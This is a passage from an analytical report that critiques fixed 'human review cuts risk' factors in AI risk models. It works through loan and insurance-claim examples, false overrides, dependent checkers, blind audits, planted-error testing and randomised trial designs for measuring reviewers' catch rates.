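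The assumption had some support, since a different crew had regained control of the first aircraft the day before it crashed. But a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

### AI risk models

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a general formula for the expected loss from an AI decision:

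expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the AI fails, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The middle term is the probability that a failure turns into harm, given how automated the system is. Srivastava and Sah prove that if acting on a failed output always does harm, the middle term equals the probability that someone or something acts on it. When a person's review is the only safeguard, the middle term is 1 − d, where d is the share of errors the person catches.

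In one example, a bank uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm, and the bank loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% cause harm because reviewers catch the other 85%. This cuts the monthly loss by a factor of 5.7, to $225,000. Review costs $100,000 a month, so the bank saves $950,000 overall.

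Srivastava and Sah give no data for the 85% figure and call the example "intentionally stylised". In most of the experiments described earlier, people caught between a fifth and a half of an AI's mistakes. The table shows how much the result depends on the 85% figure.

| Reviewers catch | Monthly loss | Saved by review | Net gain after paying for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $225,000 | $1,050,000 | $950,000 |
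| 50% | $750,000 | $525,000 | $425,000 |
| 20% | $1,200,000 | $75,000 | −$25,000 |

The formula also assumes that harm occurs only when the AI is wrong, so it leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the 970 correct decisions, they would add about 19 errors a month while preventing 21. If each added error also cost $50,000, the bank's gain of $950,000 would become a loss of $20,000. A wrongly refused loan probably costs much less than $50,000, but the model leaves out that cost entirely.

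The example also applies the 85% to every failure, even though people review only approvals above $10,000. If more than 15% of failures were in smaller loans or wrongful refusals, reviewers couldn't catch 85% of the total even if they never made a mistake.

Srivastava and Sah's main case study is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. They estimate that human approval of unusual orders and a switch that halts trading after five minutes would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. They again assume that 15% of failures would cause harm, and justify this figure only as consistent with the expected direction of the effect. A five-minute halt might have prevented most of the loss by itself, so even if the 15% is right, it is little evidence of how much human review helps.

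Srivastava and Sah leave testing to future work. They suggest studying more than 500 incidents, along with records of failures that people caught in time. Without those records, nobody can calculate the share of failures that caused harm. But they also suggest that insurers could use the middle term to set prices, and that organisations could use it to decide which systems need more oversight under the EU's AI Act. A made-up value would do real damage in either use.

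Other models treat human review similarly. The food-aid simulation from the first section assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, which reduces those errors by a factor of 5. Radpour, arguing for AI as a second safety check in laboratories, uses a hypothetical person who spots 80% of hazards.

The table compares the sources of these numbers.

| Use | What the person is assumed to do | Factor | Source of the number |
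|---|---|---|---|
| Second check in THERP, moderate dependence, p = 10% | Miss 23% of the errors the first person missed | 4.4 | Undocumented weight, and an example value for p |
| Response to an alarm in LOPA | Respond correctly 90% of the time | 10 | Industry convention, sometimes with an analysis of the particular alarm |
| C2 hazard in ISO 26262 | Avoid harm at least 90% of the time | At least 10 | Expert judgement, sometimes with driver tests |
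| MCAS failure on the 737 MAX | Respond correctly within about four seconds | None stated | Boeing's assumption, with incomplete simulator tests |
| Loan decisions (Srivastava and Sah) | Catch 85% of failures | 5.7 | Modellers' assumption |
| Food-aid simulation | Correct 80% of flagged errors | 5 | Modellers' assumption |

### Is a rough number better than none?

The best defence of these factors is that they make an assumption explicit. A company that says only that "a person reviews every output" is also assuming some catch rate, without stating it. If the company writes down 85%, a critic can ask for the evidence and try 40% instead to see whether the system still looks safe.

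Nuclear safety offers some support for this view. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made the first systematic estimate of accident risk at US reactors. It drew heavy criticism, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, small leaks and operator errors, which the study had identified as important sources of risk, both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident. Minogue noted that before the THERP handbook, many analysts had left human performance out of their calculations.

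The defence depends on someone criticising and updating the factors. Minogue expected the handbook to be a "living document", yet its weights for dependence have remained in use through several generations of reactor operators. Boeing's assumption about pilots was also explicit enough to test, but the company's tests left out the alarms that made the assumption fail.

Swain and Guttmann recommended their rough numbers mainly for comparing options within a plant, where an error that affects every option equally may not change which one is best. An AI risk model with an assumed catch rate could similarly help decide whether the loan bank should spend its next $100,000 on a more accurate model or on more reviewers, but the answer could change if the true catch rate were 20% rather than 85%. Deciding whether the bank's system is safe enough to use requires a measured catch rate.

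## What goes wrong with a fixed factor, and what should replace it?

A fixed factor such as "human review cuts risk by 90%" leaves out the errors that reviewers add, which can outnumber the errors they remove. A better estimate uses separate ranges for the AI's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate. An organisation can measure all three by auditing its own cases. Planting known errors is a quicker way to estimate the catch rate, but reviewers tend to find planted errors more easily than real ones.

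### Five assumptions in one number

Anyone who applies the 90% figure to a new AI system makes at least five assumptions:

1. The catch rate is constant. In the test of Claude Code, the share of dangerous commands that people stopped fell from about 17% to 5% during a session.
2. Reviewers never spoil correct outputs. In most of the experiments described earlier, people changed between 5% and 20% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.
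3. Safeguards miss errors independently. Google's mammography AI found 54% of all cancers but only 25% of those that radiologists had missed at screening, although some of these were probably not yet visible.
4. Results transfer from the study to the workplace. Almost the same experiment gave a factor of 2.7 for bird photographs and 0.87 for hotel reviews.
5. The errors people catch are as serious as the ones they miss. The experts who checked an AI's scores for teaching videos objected more often to large errors than to small ones. If larger errors do more harm, a factor based on the number of errors would understate the benefit.

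European data protection authorities also warn against assuming that human review helps. CNIL (2024), the French authority, notes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it lists several assumptions it considers flawed, including that people and machines work better together.

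### Three safeguards, worked through

Suppose an insurer uses an AI to decide claims, and three people check each decision in turn. Each of them, working alone, would catch half of the AI's wrong decisions. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

which is a factor of 8. If each checker instead depends highly on the one before, in the sense that nuclear engineers use, they miss 75% of the errors that the previous checker missed. The share that all three miss is then

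0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 28.1%

and the factor falls to 3.6.

Neither factor includes false overrides, in which a checker changes a right decision to a wrong one. Suppose each of the three checkers would do this to 2% of right decisions, and any of them can overturn the AI. Independent checkers would together make 5.9% of right decisions wrong. Highly dependent checkers would make only 4.0% wrong, because they tend to raise the same false alarms. The table shows the share of final decisions that are wrong.

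| AI error rate | Predicted by a fixed factor of 8 | Independent checkers | Highly dependent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.25% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 0.63% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 1.25% | 6.5% | 6.4% |

Independent checkers reduce errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 6.3% of cases, and highly dependent checkers only if it is wrong in more than 5.2%. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the checkers at least quadruple the number of errors.

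Adding a checker can also increase errors. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, two independent checkers would leave 6.1% of decisions wrong, and adding the third would raise this to 6.5%.

The insurer could instead change a decision only when at least two of the three checkers object. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, independent checkers would cut the error rate to 0.6%, but highly dependent ones would increase it to 2.0% because they would often raise the same false alarms.

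### Which number matters most?

The insurer probably doesn't know any of these values exactly, so a sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to show how much that uncertainty matters. The table starts with an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases and the three highly dependent checkers, who raise the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. The catch rates cover roughly the range found in earlier experiments. The false override rates are illustrative. Most are lower than in those experiments because people who only approve finished work may override less often.

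| Input | Range | Effect of review at the low end | Effect of review at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 1% to 10% | 3.2 points more errors | 3.6 points fewer |
| Each checker's catch rate | 20% to 70% | 2.0 points more | 0.6 points fewer |
| Each checker's false override rate | 0.5% to 5% | 2.6 points fewer | 5.6 points more |
| Dependence between checkers | None to complete | 1.2 points more | 0.6 points fewer |

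A fixed factor leaves out the false override rate, which matters most here. By the residual-error formula, raising the overall catch rate, d, by one percentage point removes e points of error, while raising the overall false override rate, f, by one point adds 1 − e points. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a one-point change in the false override rate therefore changes the error 19 times as much as a one-point change in the catch rate. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, it changes the error 99 times as much.

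Changing several inputs together gives a much wider range. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the table's best values for the checkers, with high dependence, leave 2.2% of decisions wrong, and the worst leave 15.2%. The risk-reduction factor could therefore range from 4.6 to 0.66. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, review raises the error rate slightly even with the best values.

These extremes are less likely than they appear in a simple table, because reviewers who catch more errors also tend to wrongly override more correct answers. An analyst should therefore take both rates from the same reviewers, rather than combine the highest catch rate from one study with the lowest false override rate from another.

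### Blind audits

In a blind audit, someone works out the right answer for a sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the reviewers' decision. Seeing either one first would prime the auditor, just as the AI's output primes the reviewers. The insurer can then compare the auditor's answers with both the AI's original output and the reviewers' decision, which measures the effect of review without releasing any unreviewed decisions.

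Suppose the AI decides 10,000 claims, 5% of them wrongly, and the three highly dependent checkers review them all:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,125 | 141 | 9,266 |
| Overridden | 375 | 359 | 734 |

The checkers correct 359 wrong decisions and make 375 right ones wrong, so review adds 16 errors. The 141 missed errors don't affect this result, because those decisions would be wrong with or without review. So the insurer only needs to audit the overrides to find out whether review reduces errors.

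Estimating the catch rate still requires auditing accepted decisions, which takes more cases because errors among them are rare. If auditors check all 734 overrides and a random 1,000 of the accepted decisions, they should find about 15 missed errors. If they find exactly 15, the 95% interval for missed errors among all accepted decisions is about 78 to 228, which corresponds to a catch rate between 61% and 82%.

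The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends similar measures, including recording and analysing every override and auditing a set share of decisions, such as 10%. The number of audited cases matters more than the percentage, though. Auditing 10% would be about right for this insurer, but an organisation with 500 cases would learn very little from auditing 50.

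Such measurements take more work than filling in a form. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can show that reviewers have an override button, but not whether they use it on the right cases.

Audits also require a right answer that someone can establish, which is possible for an insurance payment but not for many bail decisions.

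### How many clean cases are enough?

If auditors find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. When a share q of cases are wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − q)^k. This chance falls to 5% when k is about 3/q, so auditors who check that many cases and find no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below q. They need about 300 error-free cases to show that it is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

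Lijo uses the rule to calculate how many of an AI's drafts must be audited before people can stop checking them. In the earlier example, where checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%, it takes 352 audited drafts, all without errors, to establish that the AI's error rate is that low.

Auditors can also use the rule to test a fixed factor. With a factor of 8, the insurer's error rate should fall from 10% to 1.25%, and confirming this prediction would take about 240 error-free cases. If the real rate is 6.4%, as it would be with highly dependent checkers, auditors have a 96% chance of finding an error in the first 50 cases. One error wouldn't disprove the prediction, but the insurer would then need a larger sample of about 4.7/q cases, with no further errors, to confirm it.

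The sample must be random, and the auditors must not miss errors. If they miss half the errors, 300 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 2%. The count should also start again when the insurer installs a new version of the AI, because the old cases provide little evidence about the new system's errors.

### Planting errors

Airports have long used seeded errors to measure how well people search. Software projects images of guns, bombs and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners learn immediately whether a suspected threat was one of the fakes. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport.

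Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. The projected-threat scores were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

Comparing individual screeners takes many seeded errors. At first, about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison. By the end of the four years, nearly 190 were needed, because most screeners did so well that their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took between 159 and 324 seeded errors per screener.

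Some fakes are easy to spot because they look artificial. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 projected threats. They estimate that removing images with odd angles, the only flaw that made threats easier to find, would raise the share of missed threats from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artificial images therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap between fake and real threats. Screeners may also learn to recognize the fakes, or covert testers may choose harder items.

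Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a much larger gap when they tested software that checks an AI's answers to questions about a database. The software withheld 70% to 100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7% of the answers the AI had got wrong on its own. It also withheld 35.7% of correct answers. The planted errors were the kinds the software was built to catch. People may find real errors harder to catch for a similar reason, if whoever plants the errors thinks only of familiar ones.

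When AI systems review scientific papers, the share of planted errors they find depends on which errors are planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Seven were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The insurer should therefore plant errors of varying difficulty, including missing documents as well as wrong figures.

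Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases are tests. Forensic analysts usually know when they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate their accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory avoids this problem. Its staff studied how evidence normally reaches each department, then created test cases that looked like real ones.

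Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert, so the measured catch rate may hold only while the planting continues. Planted errors don't measure false overrides, so the insurer still needs to audit the decisions its reviewers overturn.

### Randomised trials and changing habits

An audit can show that review as a whole works, but not which part of it helps. To test whether a new warning on doubtful claims helps, the insurer could show the warning on a random half of those claims and compare the final error rates of the two halves.

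The same people handle both halves, which is a problem because after seeing many warnings they may learn to ignore them, or become less careful with claims that have none. They also see only half as many warnings as they would if the insurer used them for every doubtful claim, so any such habit may be weaker in the trial than in normal use.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. The Wisconsin bail trial, which randomised by case, tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no evidence that they did, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

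One of Wang and Baiocchi's models shows how misleading such a trial can be. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and constant use eventually makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. A trial that shows people the AI's advice in half of cases would produce only half of that change, so in full use they would agree with the AI 10 points more often than in the trial. An insurer that relied on the trial would therefore overestimate people's catch rate by 10 points. It would also underestimate the benefit of the AI's advice, because the AI is usually right and people's accuracy in full use would be 8 points higher than in the trial.

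Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the AI's help, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing new users with long-term users on the same date shows how habits develop. Comparing people who have just lost the AI's help with people who never had it shows whether the former users have gained or lost skill.

In simulations where people gradually came to trust the AI more, this design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising by case did, even when habits changed a lot. When habits changed less, it needed 833 or even 3,678. An insurer with 30 reviewers would do better to give the warning to a random half of them for the whole trial. That wouldn't separate first reactions from later habits, but it would allow the habits to develop.

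### When is a fixed factor good enough?

A fixed factor is defensible for comparing options if the result stays the same across all plausible values. The food-aid simulation *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* varies its assumptions one at a time, including the share of errors that reviewers correct. In every version, combining AI flags with statistical risk scores cost less than using risk scores alone, in most of the states where both methods could bring payment errors below 6%, the level at which states will have to start paying part of the benefits.

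The same assumptions are much less reliable for predicting whether a particular state will get below 6%. Washington, D.C., would need to eliminate about 57% of its payment errors by value, and the combined approach eliminates 55%, so a small change in how many errors reviewers correct could determine whether the district reaches the target.

The assumed factor can even determine which option looks better. For the Knight Capital trading loss, Srivastava and Sah estimate that better software testing would have cut the loss by 90%, and better oversight would have cut it by 83%. They assume that 15% of failures would still have caused harm under better oversight. If that share were below about 9%, oversight would have cut the loss more than testing.

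A fixed factor is also reasonable for a narrow task if someone has recently measured it with the same system, staff and workload. Having an operator stop a train when an alarm sounds is a good candidate, especially if an unnecessary stop does little harm, because the factor leaves out false alarms.

An organisation with no measurements yet could assume that its reviewers don't reduce risk, as some chemical companies do with alarms. Even that assumption is too optimistic if the reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix.
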